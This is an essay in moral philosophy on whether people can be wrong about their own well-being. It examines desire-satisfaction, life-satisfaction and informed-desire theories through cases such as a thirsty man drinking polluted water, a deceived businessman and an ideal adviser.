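# Can people be wrong about what is good for them? Endorsement, delusion, self-destruction and chosen ignorance, and learning values from preferences

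## What it means for endorsement to make something good for you

Well-being, which philosophers also call welfare or prudential value, is what is good for a person in itself. On many theories of well-being, a person's own attitudes determine what is good for her. A friendship, a career or a quiet afternoon is good for her because she wants it, values it or is satisfied with it. "Endorsement" here covers all these attitudes. But people seem able to endorse things that do them no good, when they hold false beliefs, seek their own harm or would rather not know the truth. Whether they are mistaken, and about what, depends a good deal on how one defines the terms.

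### Well-being, morality and achievement

A life can be morally good without being good for the person who lives it. In *Happiness and Well-Being*, Heathwood illustrates this with Korva, a student who loves meat. He stipulates that there are strong moral reasons against eating meat from factory farms, the only kind she can get. In one future she keeps eating it, seldom thinks about the question and feels good about her life. In the other she gives it up out of conviction, enjoys her meals less, drifts from her friends and family, and loses some of her health. Giving up meat makes her life morally better but worse for her. A reader who doubts the premise about meat can substitute another sacrifice that is morally better but leaves the person worse off.

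Achievement is also distinct from well-being. Someone who masters the jazz trombone has excelled at something worthwhile, but may have endured years of drudgery to do it. Heathwood counts that drudgery as a loss of well-being, and he treats the meaning of a life as a further, separate matter. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, also distinguishes what is good for a person from what makes the world better. A wicked man's thriving may be a bad thing, even though it is good for him. Most people feel that something is wrong with a cruel or pointless life, but they may be responding to the cruelty or pointlessness itself, in which case the feeling doesn't settle how well the life goes for the person living it.

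Well-being also concerns what is good in itself, as opposed to what brings good things about. Heathwood tells them apart by imagining the thing without its usual effects. If a lottery winner immediately loses all the money in a foolish investment, or a man with no teeth goes to his regular dental checkup, neither seems any better off. Winning lotteries and visiting dentists are therefore only derivatively good, meaning that their value comes from a connection with something that is basically good. The connection is usually causal, but it can take other forms. An anesthetic is good because it prevents pain, a negative test result because it is a sign of health, and an evening because of the good moments it contains.

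### Subjectivism and objectivism

People want nearly everything they call good for them, such as friendship, knowledge or freedom. Heathwood adapts a question from Plato's *Euthyphro* to ask whether a person wants friends because friendship is good for her, or whether friendship is good for her because she wants it. Subjectivism is the view that what is good for a person depends wholly on her own attitudes, actual or hypothetical. Objectivism is the view that some things are good or bad for a person regardless of her attitudes to them.

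Heathwood has a stricter formula for subjectivism, which omits hypothetical attitudes for simplicity. A thing is basically good for a person if and only if either she has a certain satisfied pro-attitude toward it, or it involves her having such an attitude toward something. A pro-attitude is any positive attitude, and it is satisfied when its object is real or she believes it is. The second half of the formula is meant to cover happiness. A woman who has just refinished her floors is pleased with them but may have no attitude toward her own pleasure. A theory on which the pleasure is what benefits her still counts as subjectivist.

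Subjectivism is different from the view that only states of mind matter. Knowledge, for example, is at least partly a state of mind, but a theory that counts it as good even for people who don't care about it is objective. An objective theory needs only one good that is independent of people's attitudes, and it can also count enjoyment as a good.

Hybrid views hold that a thing benefits a person only if it is worthwhile and she endorses it. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* describes such theories as combining a pro-attitude constraint with an objective value constraint. Derek Parfit sketched one in 1984, on which what is good for someone is to have knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting just these things.

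### Four forms of endorsement

Heathwood lists about a dozen pro-attitudes, including valuing a thing, liking it, being fond of it, and having it as a goal. Four forms of endorsement are enough to show the problem: wanting a thing, wanting to want it, judging it good for oneself, and being satisfied with it.

A smoker wants a cigarette but wishes he did not. He judges that it is bad for him, and he is content with his life. An ordinary, clear-headed person can have all these attitudes at once, but theories that base well-being on different ones imply different conclusions about whether the cigarette is good for him.

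The cigarette is good for the smoker in itself, even if it harms his lungs, if fulfilling any desire is good for him, but not if the only desires that count are those he wants to have. Some philosophers have favored this restriction because of addiction. Parfit imagined an offer of daily injections of an addictive drug, with free supplies for life. Each morning, the person would wake with a very strong desire for the drug and immediately fulfill it. He thought few people would accept. The restriction explains why, but Heathwood objects in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that it also implies that nothing is good in itself for animals or for people who never reflect on their desires.

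If the smoker's judgment determines what is good for him, the cigarette is bad for him. Satisfaction is different again, because here it means satisfaction with his whole life. L. W. Sumner, the main defender of a theory based on life satisfaction, requires that the satisfaction be informed and autonomous. If the smoker's satisfaction meets these conditions, his life is going well, cigarettes included, but the theory gives no separate answer about whether the cigarette he is about to light is good for him.

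In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioral sense, which is being disposed to act to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. A smoker can want a cigarette in the behavioral sense, and reach for the packet, even though the prospect of smoking doesn't appeal to him at all. Heathwood proposes that this difference matters to well-being.

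### The strong claim and two weaker ones

The strongest claim about endorsement is that a person's endorsement of something is enough to make it good for her, and that she cannot be mistaken about this. "Good" here has to mean basically good, since nobody thinks that endorsing a means guarantees that it will work. How the two parts of the claim are related depends on the form of endorsement.

If the relevant form of endorsement is judging a thing good for oneself, the second part follows from the first, because the judgment becomes true as soon as the person makes it. If the relevant form is wanting, the person's judgment can still be false. Suppose the smoker wants his cigarette but thinks it bad in itself, as a daily humiliation, apart from any harm to his lungs. If wanting it makes it good for him, his judgment is false. So nobody can consistently hold the strong claim for every form of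 endorsement and also hold that whatever a person rejects is bad for her, because the same cigarette would then be both good and bad in itself for the same man. Anyone who wants to defend both claims has to choose which form of endorsement they apply to.

The strong claim still leaves some room for error. A person can be wrong about her own attitudes. For instance, she may think she wants a career that she has only learned to talk about. She can also fail to endorse something that would have been good for her, since the claim covers only things she endorses.

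The economist John Harsanyi came close to the strong claim in 1977 with a principle he called preference autonomy. In deciding what is good or bad for an individual, he wrote, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". That sentence alone doesn't settle whether the wants need correcting first. Most subjectivists think they do, or restrict the relevant wants in some other way. Heathwood remarks that philosophers seldom defend the theory that satisfying any actual desire is good for the person who has it. Subjectivists need not accept the strong claim, because if a person's good depends on what she would want once informed, what she wants now can be wrong.

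Two weaker claims often accompany the strong one. One is that nothing is good for a person unless she endorses it. This makes endorsement necessary, whereas the strong claim makes it sufficient. Augustine, in a passage that Heathwood quotes, held that a man is blessed only if he has everything he wills and also "wills nothing ill". On such a view, nobody thrives against his own will, but a man can will the wrong things and be worse off than he thinks.

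The other weaker claim is that people should not overrule a person's decisions about her own life. This is a claim about how to treat people, and no theory of well-being settles it. A doctor can believe that her patient is making a terrible mistake and still think the decision is the patient's to make. Someone who accepts the strong claim can also favor stopping a man from getting what he wants because it would harm his neighbors. People who ask "Who are you to say what is good for her?" are very often objecting to interference, and one can agree with that objection without thinking that she is right about her own good.

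### The alienation constraint

The main motive for subjectivism is the thought that nothing can be good for someone if it leaves her completely cold. The statement of this thought that others quote comes from Peter Railton's *Facts and values* (2003), which sets aside moral and aesthetic value and asks only about non-moral goodness, the kind at issue when people dispute what someone's good consists in. Railton argues that whatever is intrinsically valuable for a person must be linked to something that the person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive" if rational and aware. To suppose otherwise, he writes, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". The requirement that what is good for a person must be able to engage her is the alienation constraint, which objectivists dispute.

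Heathwood admits that an objectivist may take Railton's remark as merely restating subjectivism, so he offers a case. Henry reads a list of objective goods in a philosophy book and sets out to acquire them. Knowledge is on the list, so he works through an entomology textbook and learns a vast amount about insects. He is not interested in what he has learned, never will be, and never finds a use for it. Heathwood expects readers to agree that Henry has gained nothing. He tells a similar story about Ira, who kept up friendships through his twenties because people had told him to. Ira took no pleasure in them, and after letting them lapse he wondered why he had not done so sooner.

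Even if one shares these reactions, they do not establish the strong claim. Even if Henry gains nothing from what he does not care about, he may not gain from everything he does care about. The constraint is a necessary condition for something to be good for a person, and the hybrid view meets it as well as subjectivism does. Railton's proviso loosens the constraint further, since something a person is indifferent to today may meet it if she would find it attractive when rational and aware.

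### Mistakes about means and mistakes about ends

A woman hopes for snow in the mountains only because she has a skiing trip coming up. It snows, but she has had to cancel, so she is no better off even though her desire has come true. Heathwood uses the case to separate instrumental desires, which are for a thing as a means to something else, from desires for a thing for its own sake, which he calls intrinsic and others call basic. In another of his examples, someone wants to turn on a CD player only to hear the Pixies. Heathwood points out that nothing has gone well for the listener if the machine comes on and no music follows. Desire theorists usually count only basic desires, but this restriction is a little awkward in some cases. A father may want to see straight As on his son's report card purely for what they lead to, but it seems wrong to say that reading the card does him no good.

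A mistake about means is a false belief about what will lead to the thing you want. Subjectivists can accept that people make many of these. A mistake about ends would be wanting something for its own sake, with no confusion about where it leads, when it is not good for you at all. John Rawls imagined a gifted man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and accepted that the good for this man is counting grass. Many objectivists would say that the man has made a mistake about ends. In *The problem of defective desires*, Heathwood (2005) collects other candidates from critics of the desire theory: desires that are irrational, base, poorly cultivated, pointless or artificially aroused, and the desire to be badly off. He argues that none of them refutes the theory.

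The catalogue also includes ill-informed desires, some of which are hard to assign to either kind of mistake. Heathwood describes craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, so counting only basic desires does not exclude this one, but the fact he has missed is about the pie's effects.

Other people might try to tell what a person endorses from her revealed preferences, which they infer from what she chooses, or from her stated preferences, which she reports, including by rating or comparing options. The smoker's purchases reveal a preference for cigarettes, but if a researcher asks him, he may well state the opposite. Economists have long been drawn to choices because they are observable. In 1920, A. C. Pigou took welfare to consist of states of consciousness and proposed to measure them in money, by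 way of people's desires. On Heathwood's account, later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and came to treat the satisfaction of preferences as well-being itself rather than a sign of it. The smoker's case is a reason for caution about that step. His purchases are good evidence only of wanting in the behavioral sense, and his answers will depend on whether he is asked about his cravings, his wishes about them, his judgment or his life.

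### Four test cases

Four cases challenge the strong claim. In the first, the person is missing a fact about consequences; in the second, he doesn't know the truth about the things he is happy with; in the third, he may be missing nothing; and in the fourth, she has chosen not to learn a fact. The man at the river resembles a thirsty hiker in Heathwood's book, and Heathwood credits the deceived businessman to Shelly Kagan.

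- A thirsty man comes to a river and badly wants to drink from it. The water is polluted, he has no idea of this, and he drinks.
- A businessman dies happy, certain that his family loves him and that his firm is a success. In fact his wife was having affairs, his children thought him a fool and only pretended to love him, and his partner was embezzling from the firm.
- A man who feels guilty about something he did years ago goes looking for a miserable job, as a punishment. He finds one, hates it as much as he meant to, and wants to stay.
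- A woman could take a medical test that would tell her whether she is going to develop a serious disease. She refuses it, because she would rather not know.

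## The view that what you actually want settles what is good for you

The man at the river wants to drink, but he would be better off not drinking. Many philosophers have thought that cases like his refute the actual-endorsement view, the form of subjectivism that counts a person's current attitudes as they are. James Griffin called the objection "overwhelming", and Fred Feldman thought it the central problem for the view. In his 2005 paper on defective desires, Heathwood tries to show that the objection fails even against a very simple version of the view, which treats desire as the relevant form of endorsement and counts people's desires without correcting them first.

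### The theory and the argument against it

The theory consists of three theses:

- Whenever a person has a basic desire and gets what she desires, that is good in itself for her. Whenever she has one and does not get what she desires, that is bad in itself for her.
- The value of getting it equals the intensity of the desire. The value of not getting it is the same number with a minus sign.
- The value of a life, or of a stretch of a life, is the sum of these values.

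Heathwood adds a rule, which he calls concurrence, that a desire counts as satisfied only if the person still has it while she is getting what she wanted. Someone who wants fame today but loses interest overnight gains nothing by becoming famous tomorrow. How long a person waited doesn't matter, but how long she both wants the thing and has it does.

He then puts the critics' objection as an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

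1. Some desires are defective, meaning that satisfying them does not make the person better off.
2. If the theory is true, no desires are defective.
3. So the theory is false.

Heathwood thinks the argument relies on an ambiguity in "defective", which can mean bad in itself or bad all things considered. Something is bad in itself for a person if adding it to her life, and changing nothing else, makes that life worse. It is bad all things considered if her life would be worse with it than without it, counting all its effects. If "defective" means bad all things considered, the first premise is plainly true, but the second is false, because the theory allows that satisfying one desire can prevent a person from satisfying many others. If it means bad in itself, the second premise is true, but Heathwood denies the first. To refute the theory, a critic needs an example of a desire whose satisfaction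 does no good even when we leave out its effects.

### The polluted river

Heathwood gives no figures for the river example, but hypothetical ones can show how the theory applies. Suppose the man's thirst has an intensity of 5, and the illness would frustrate desires worth 20 in total, such as wanting to sleep and wanting to keep his food down. If he drinks, he gets +5 and then −20, for a total of −15. If he abstains, he gets −5 for the thirst and no further loss. On this theory, abstaining is therefore better for him by 10 points.

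Heathwood then asks readers to stop both futures a few minutes after the choice, before any illness sets in. In one, the man has a parched throat and is longing for water, and in the other he has had his drink. The first now scores −5 and the second +5, and the second does seem better for him. If so, satisfying the thirst is bad only because of what comes later, and the man is mistaken only about consequences. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) states the general rule that we can criticize a desire for what satisfying it leads to or prevents, but never in itself.

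On this theory a person can be badly wrong about what is good for her overall, and a stranger who knows about the pollution can know better. Her own opinion of her life does not settle the matter either. As Heathwood notes in his survey of the desire theory, a person may prefer a life that contains less preference satisfaction, and a theory that adds up satisfactions will then rank the lives differently than she does. On Heathwood's theory, a woman's wish to have led a hard life rather than an easy one is only one of the desires to be added up. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that life satisfaction theories are equivalent to a rival kind of desire theory, which counts only a person's desires about her life as a whole, or a large part of it. The paper claims that this is the only subjectivist theory on which you decide what makes your life go well.

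### Dentists, gadgets and background music

The same reasoning applies to a man who knows he needs to see a dentist but stays away because he dreads the drill. He avoids an unpleasant hour but gets toothache and trouble eating. Heathwood adds that if the man were going to die right after the appointment whatever he did, he would be better off skipping it. This is hard to deny, and it supports the claim that the desire to avoid drilling is bad only because of what it leads to.

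Advertising can also create a desire artificially. Heathwood imagines a sleepless viewer of infomercials who comes to want a vacuum device that cuts hair. Often such a buyer no longer wants the device by the time he has it, in which case the concurrence rule implies that getting it does him no good. If he still wants it but has wrecked his budget to buy it, the purchase may be bad for him all things considered. But if he could afford it and is glad to have it, both when it arrives and afterward, the theory implies that he is better off. Heathwood accepts this because he thinks an objectionable origin is not enough to make a desire defective.

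Heathwood replies to the objection about poor taste in the same way. A man who likes only Muzak, the piped music of waiting rooms, may get bored with it sooner than his twin gets bored with Mozart, and may never want it as intensely, so he may get less out of music over his lifetime. But if the brothers want and enjoy their music equally for an hour, Heathwood sees no reason to say that one of them is worse off during that hour.

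### The reply from other scales

Critics also object that satisfying base or pointless desires does a person little or no good, even if nothing bad follows. Feldman imagined a terrorist who hates children, wants above all to see them suffer, and spends his life successfully pursuing this. Heathwood adapts an example from G. E. Moore, in which people's strongest desires are for endless sex with animals. The theory implies that all these people are doing very well, as long as few of their desires are frustrated.

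Heathwood accepts the theory's implication that the terrorist is thriving, and tries to make it less shocking. The theory does not imply that anyone should let the terrorist carry on, and his life can rank very low on scales other than well-being, such as virtue, dignity and achievement. Heathwood also argues that people are outraged partly because such a horrible man is thriving, and that a theory on which he was not thriving could not explain that outrage.

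Nobody is outraged by the man who counts blades of grass, so Heathwood needs another explanation for his case. He considers several meanings of "pointless". The man wants to count for its own sake, so the counting is not a bad means to something else. It is morally neutral, but so are stamp collecting and playing the piano. It may lack excellence, but Heathwood treats excellence as another scale, separate from well-being. He also points out that stopping the man would probably harm him.

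This reply does not show that people who pity the grass counter are thinking only of excellence. A mother whose son spent his life counting grass might be dismayed for his sake, and what we want for someone's sake is a natural test of what we think is good for him. Heathwood says that we want the people we love to achieve worthwhile things as well as to be well off. The mother could be dismayed because she thinks her son is badly off or because she wanted him to achieve something worthwhile, so her reaction does little to decide between the theories.

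Heathwood anticipates the complaint that he has defined well-being so narrowly that no objection to his view could succeed. He answers that many other writers also separate well-being from virtue and excellence, and that well-being in this sense still gives people reasons to act. On his account, the grass counter has a reason to count, and even the terrorist has a reason of this kind to act as he does, although it need not give anyone else a reason to help him.

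### When no frustration follows

Heathwood's defense in the river and dentist cases depends on what happens later. If the water killed the man instantly and painlessly, he would suffer no later frustration. The theory could still explain why drinking was a mistake by comparing his life with the one he would have had, since death deprives him of everything he would have gone on to want and get. A Case that involved neither later frustration nor such a loss would be harder for the theory to explain.

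Suppose the water slowly wears away the man's curiosity and his attachment to his friends, and gives him an equally strong passion for daytime television. He wants his new life as much as he wanted the old one, and he gets what he wants as often. The totals are the same, so the theory implies that the water did him no harm. He may once have strongly wanted not to end up like this, but he no longer does, so under the concurrence rule that desire doesn't count. Heathwood could say that the man has lost something on the scale of excellence. Anyone who thinks the water took away things that were good for him will find this inadequate.

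Brainwashing raises the same difficulty. Heathwood says he can make sense of calling an implanted desire inauthentic only if this means that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires. Satisfying it would then tend to be bad for her all things considered. But this reply becomes weaker as the brainwashing becomes more thorough, because fewer conflicting desires remain.

The river example is also limited, because it does not test the theory on a basic desire that itself rests on an error. In Heathwood's description, the man's basic desire is to quench his thirst, and he is mistaken only about the water. Suppose instead that a woman treasures wearing a medal that she believes was her grandfather's. It was really a stranger's, and she never finds out. If she wants to wear her grandfather's medal, she is not getting what she wants, and the theory counts a frustration that she will never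 feel. If she wants to wear the medal in her drawer, she is getting what she wants and is better off. She would probably see no difference between the two descriptions, but the theory counts the medal as a benefit under one and a loss under the other.

### Remote desires

Heathwood wrote in 2005 that he thought the simple theory was "probably false", because people want things that have very little to do with them. This objection is separate from the problem of defective desires. Parfit imagined meeting a sick stranger on a train and strongly wanting him to recover. The stranger recovers long afterward, but Parfit never hears of it. Shelly Kagan imagined a lover of prime numbers who hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. If it is, the simple theory implies that his life has gone better, which Kagan calls absurd.

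Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life. Heathwood rejects this because it excludes too much. If someone badly wants a team to win, its victory is surely good for him. In his 2006 paper, Heathwood requires instead that the person be aware of getting what she wants. In the official version of his theory, welfare consists in believing that one is getting what one wants. The theory also counts looking forward to something as a benefit. A man who wants rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, and believes for years that he will have it, benefits from that belief even if his tastes change a week before the party.

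Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, defends a more demanding condition. A desire's satisfaction benefits a person at a given time only if she is aware at that time both that she has the desire and that it is satisfied. Forrester leaves open whether this is sufficient or whether ill-informed and base desires should also be excluded.

Heathwood's repair stops a stranger's recovery from benefiting Parfit if Parfit never learns of it, but it also stops an undiscovered betrayal from being bad in itself for the deceived businessman. Under the 2005 theory, the businessman wants his family's love and lacks it, so he is worse off whether or not he finds out. Under the 2006 theory, his belief that they love him is enough.

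### Wanting something and being attracted to it

Heathwood's 2005 theory counts all basic desires. By 2019 he counted only desires that involve genuine attraction, leaving out wants in the merely behavioral sense, meaning whatever moves a person to act. Suppose you and a friend both long for the last slice of pizza, and you pretend to be full so she can have it. You crave it all evening but never wish you had chosen differently. You got what you most wanted in the behavioral sense, so if such wants counted, you would have sacrificed nothing. Counting only attraction makes your choice a sacrifice, because you gave up what appealed to you. Heathwood adds that if you were more strongly attracted to your friend's enjoyment than to the slice, giving it away really would be in your interest.

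Heathwood makes a similar point about a smoker who spends a month resisting constant cravings. At every moment the smoker does what he is most disposed to do, which is not to smoke, so a behavioral theory implies that he has had a good month. He would call it a dreadful month, though one worth enduring for his health. In a starker example from Warren Quinn, a man is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, but has no interest in hearing it. Heathwood thinks the man gains nothing by turning on radios, and that Parfit's addict gains nothing from his morning injection if it holds no appeal for him. But if it does appeal to him and has no bad effects, Heathwood says the addict benefits, much as someone does from discovering a new hobby.

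This gives the actual-endorsement view another way to explain how people go wrong. A woman can work for years toward something that never attracts her and achieve it, yet get no benefit from the success itself. Heathwood concedes that attraction is harder to measure than behavior, but says that a theory of welfare is no more likely to be true because it relies on something easy to measure.

He describes attraction through near-synonyms and typical signs, such as enthusiasm and gusto, without strictly defining it. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies, 2025) proposes using pleasure to supply the missing definition. A person's attitude makes a thing good for her if and only if she is disposed to take pleasure in it, and bad for her if and only if she is disposed to take displeasure in it. On this view, the thing itself is good for her in addition to the pleasure, so someone who enjoys the thought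 of a success that never happened misses a real benefit.

Pallies also rejects the symmetry in Heathwood's second thesis, which says that not getting something you want is exactly as bad for you as getting it is good. He imagines two violinists playing at a party, both of whom would prefer the guests to listen. The beginner expects to be ignored and doesn't mind, but would be thrilled by the guests' attention, so an attentive audience is very good for her and an inattentive one hardly matters. The diva takes attention for granted and would hate to be ignored, so an inattentive audience is very bad for her and an attentive one is of little value. A single number for the strength of each woman's preference cannot represent both how good it is for her to be heard and how bad it is to be ignored.

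Pallies treats ill-informed wants as a problem for all subjectivists. He thinks they should do without a rule excluding such wants, but he gives no argument for this, so his theory adds nothing to Heathwood's answer about the river. He does argue that judging a thing good is not enough to make it good. Eva believes that walking to work through the park is good for her, and she values these walks, but she enjoys neither the walks nor the thought of them. Pallies says she would lose nothing if she gradually stopped valuing them. The example is inconclusive, however, because Eva adopted the belief from her parents as a child and never examined it. Someone who thinks that a person's judgments determine her good could say that the walks fail to benefit Eva because the judgment was never really her own.

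## The view that only informed wants count

On the informed-endorsement view, what is good for a person depends on the attitudes she would have if she were informed and made no errors of reasoning. The woman who treasures a stranger's medal would stop treasuring it if she learned whose it was, so on this view wearing it does her no good, however we describe her desire. The man at the river would not want to drink if he knew about the pollution, so drinking is not good for him either.

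Information can also give people new wants. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. Pineapple could be good for him even though he doesn't want it now. The simple desire theory can agree, but only because he would start wanting the taste once he tasted it. The informed-endorsement view counts what he would want if he knew what pineapple was like, whether or not he ever finds out.

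### From Sidgwick to Railton

Sobel traces the view back to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. If someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one of them for its own sake, moral considerations aside, then that option is better for her. Henry Sidgwick gave the idea its classic wording in *The Methods of Ethics*. If we explain a person's good in terms of desire, he wrote, we should look to what she would desire given a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of having it. For example, someone planning to live alone on an island may know all about the weather and the ferry times but lack the emotional forecast, because she has no idea how the third winter will feel. Sidgwick added that "desirable" in this sense need not mean what anyone ought to desire.

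In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed to call a desire rational only if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", which Loeb (1995) glosses as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Suppose a man refuses to fly because he thinks that planes often crash. His aversion is not rational if it would fade once he had properly taken in the accident figures, but it is rational in Brandt's sense if it would persist after he had taken in everything relevant, even if it looks odd to others. Brandt wanted to replace "the best thing to do" with "the rational thing to do", meaning what a fully informed person with rational desires would do.

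Railton's version appears in the same 1986 paper as his remark about alienation. He takes an actual person, A, and imagines an A who has full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and is "entirely free of cognitive error or lapses of instrumental rationality". A lapse of instrumental rationality is a failure to take the best means to one's ends. Something is good for the actual A if the informed A would want the actual A to want it. Philosophers call the informed A an ideal adviser.

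### What the adviser wants, and for whom

It matters that the adviser is choosing for the actual person rather than for herself. Suppose a woman is halfway through a detective novel and enjoying the suspense. Her fully informed counterpart knows who the murderer is and how every other detective novel ends. She can't feel suspense, so she has no wish to read the book herself. If the woman's good were whatever her counterpart wanted for herself, the novel would be no good to the woman, and neither would any other pleasure that depends on not yet knowing something. But the counterpart can remember what suspense is like and want the woman to have it. Sobel, who has criticized full-information theories, wrote in 1994 that asking what the counterpart wants for the ordinary person "neatly eschews the implausible identification of interests" between the two.

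The device also lets an adviser recommend that the actual person stay ignorant of something, which matters for people who choose not to know.

Railton's formula still has a problem when wanting something prevents a person from getting it. An insomniac may lie awake because he longs for sleep. His adviser would want him to stop wanting sleep so that he can get some, although sleep is what is good for him. The wording in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) avoids this problem: what is good for someone is what her idealized self would prefer for her actual self. The adviser can then want the man to sleep without wanting him to want sleep.

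Under either wording, the adviser may be thinking of more than the person's well-being. Korva, the student who loves meat, could have an adviser who knows all about factory farms and wants her to give up meat for moral reasons. Giving it up would still be worse for her, if we accept Heathwood's description of her two futures. Mill had set moral considerations aside, and later writers have generally agreed that only some of a person's informed desires bear on her own good. Sobel concedes that it has proved difficult to say which ones. Telling the adviser to consider only what is good for Korva would make the theory circular, because the theory was supposed to explain what is good for her.

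### Whether a subjectivist has any reason to correct wants

*Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a short blog post, argues for correcting people's attitudes. If disapproving of something were enough to make it wrong for you, your moral judgment would already be as good as it could be, and further reflection would be pointless. The same argument works against the claim that judging a thing good for yourself makes it so. It is much weaker against a theory based on wants, because the man at the river can want his drink and still be badly mistaken about what is good for him overall.

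David Enoch doubted that subjectivists were entitled to correct people's wants for missing information. In a 2005 paper, "Why Idealize?", he compared the correction to changing a watch's battery. Changing the battery makes sense because the watch is supposed to show the time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, the battery wouldn't matter, since a slow watch would be as accurate as any other. An objectivist can treat a person's wants like an ordinary watch, as evidence of what is good for her that gets better when she is well informed. But a subjectivist thinks that her wants make things good for her, so Enoch asked why they should need correcting.

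One answer is that the informed-endorsement view gives more believable results, as it does at the river. Enoch granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that people could construct any number of theories to fit those results, so a theory needs something else in its favor. Another answer, from David Lewis, is that people already reason this way. Someone who is unsure about a job tries to imagine it more fully, and trusts the wants she has afterward more than the ones she had before. Enoch thought the best explanation of this habit was that people tacitly believe in independent facts about value and think vivid imagination is a good way to detect them.

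He did allow subjectivists one reply. They could say that ordinary thinking about value is confused and propose a revised notion to replace it. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Brandt, Lewis and Railton had all offered their theories in that spirit.

Sobel's own answer starts with the example of tasting ice cream. Someone carefully testing which flavor she likes best would clear her palate between samples, vary the order, and make sure she wasn't still tasting toothpaste. These precautions ensure that she is responding to the ice cream, without assuming that there is a correct favorite to discover. Sobel thinks information does the same for wants in general. The independent facts it reveals are ordinary facts about what an option would be like, not facts about value. A person who wants something because she pictures it wrongly wants, in a sense, the thing she has pictured.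 Sobel also thinks it unlikely that philosophers rigged the theory to produce answers they already believed, since critics complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want.

This seems to me to meet Enoch's challenge for simple factual errors, but it leaves open which facts the person has to know. A man who loves his bed might never sleep happily in it again if he were fully and vividly aware of its dust mites. The mites don't affect what sleeping there is like for him, so we could exclude them by limiting the forecast to experience. But that limit would also exclude the affairs of the deceived businessman's wife, since his experience was just as he supposed. If we include every truth about the thing a person wants, we have to include the mites. Sobel asks for an accurate understanding, "phenomenological and otherwise", and it is hard to decide how much "otherwise" should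 cover.

The ice cream example also has a simpler reading. The taster had always wanted a flavor she would enjoy, and the test told her which one it was, so it corrected her only about means. Donald Hubin developed a similar theory, which counts actual basic desires and uses information only to find out what would satisfy them. This doesn't help Enoch much, because he held that favoring basic desires needs a justification just as much as favoring informed desires does. But Heathwood could accept this reading, and then the example would be no reason to abandon the simple desire theory.

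Enoch also argued that the alienation constraint supports counting actual wants, since a person's good is supposed to engage her as she is. Sobel replies that nobody feels alienated from a good merely because she didn't know she would like it. Travelers ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange for them to reject the advice because the resulting desires would not be their own. Counting all actual wants would also mean counting the ones a person disowns, such as a smoker's craving for a cigarette he wishes he did not want. Enoch's later reply to Sobel, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, maintains his objection, as its title indicates.

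### Whether one mind could compare the lives

Even if subjectivists have a good reason to consult an adviser, a coherent adviser may not be possible. She would need information about every life open to the person, the ability to understand it, and some way of knowing what each life would be like to live. She would then have to rank those lives.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal behind this view as a "birds-eye point of view", a single standpoint that takes in all the others. For one woman, it would include the outlook she would have if she had chosen a religious life and those she would have after choosing various secular ones. But as a nun she may experience prayer as the company of God, while in a secular life she may find it embarrassing. Someone who felt both at once would not know what either life was like, because the woman would not feel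 both in either life.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. One of his examples was the first kiss. A person has many possible first kisses, and a perfect forecast would have to cover all of them. If the adviser learns about them by experience, only the first can be a first kiss. By the hundredth, she is too experienced to find out what it would have been like for someone who had never kissed anyone.

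The adviser could forget each kiss before the next and recover all her memories at the end, so that she experiences a hundred first kisses. But she would have to compare them as someone who remembers all hundred, and any one of them might then seem minor to her. Someone who has just had her first kiss may think it the most important event of her year. Defenders of the theory need to specify whose reaction counts, and more information won't settle this, because the adviser already has all of it.

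A defender can reply that people compare unlike experiences all the time. Someone who has lived in both a city and a village can prefer one without experiencing both at once, and her preference seems worth more than a guess. Most choices also involve only a few options, not every life a person could lead. This reply keeps much of the view useful in practice, but gives up the claim that there is always a fact about which of any two lives is better for someone. In 2009 Sobel still counted the first-kiss objection among the serious ones, but called informed-desire accounts the most plausible available.

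### Whether the adviser has authority

Suppose a fully informed adviser is possible. She has lived thousands of lives, forgets nothing, and wants the actual person to give up medicine and keep bees. Why should the actual person care what she wants?

Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, explains that on full-information accounts, what is good for you is what an ideal adviser, yourself with full information, would tell you to pursue. Rosati argued that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. Acquiring so much information could change her in ways she has no reason to respect, so she might not recognize her fully informed self's judgments as authoritative. Loeb similarly objects that the fully informed self would be so different from the actual person that it is hard to see why that self's motivations should matter to her good, even when they are on her behalf.

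The objection uses the alienation constraint against the view it helped to inspire. Railton required that a person's good be something she would find compelling if she were rational and aware. But if becoming that aware would turn her into someone else, what that other person finds compelling may not appeal to her.

Sobel's traveler example helps somewhat with this objection. We defer to people who know more than we do, even if they aren't like us in every way. But the traveler trusts the local's advice because she expects to like the food. The adviser's recommendation has the same kind of support if the doctor would enjoy bee-keeping once she took it up. The objection is stronger when the advice would never make sense to the recipient, however long she followed it.

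In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis written in reply to Rosati, Beaulieu reports another of her objections. Rosati claimed that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, and so cannot properly address questions about what kind of person to become. For example, a timid man may have the ideal of being brave, although almost everything he now wants is safe. Beaulieu answers that personal ideals are also part of a person's motivations, so the adviser would take the ideal into account. This seems right, but it doesn't tell the adviser how much weight to give one ideal against many ordinary desires for safety.

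For the man whose drinking water slowly replaced his curiosity with a passion for television, the informed-endorsement view's verdict depends on whether we start from him before or after the change. An informed version of him beforehand might well want him to keep his curiosity and his friends, while an informed version of him afterward might be glad that both are gone. The view can therefore explain why drinking the water seemed bad for him beforehand, which the simple theory could not. But it may also imply that bringing back his old interests would now be bad for him.

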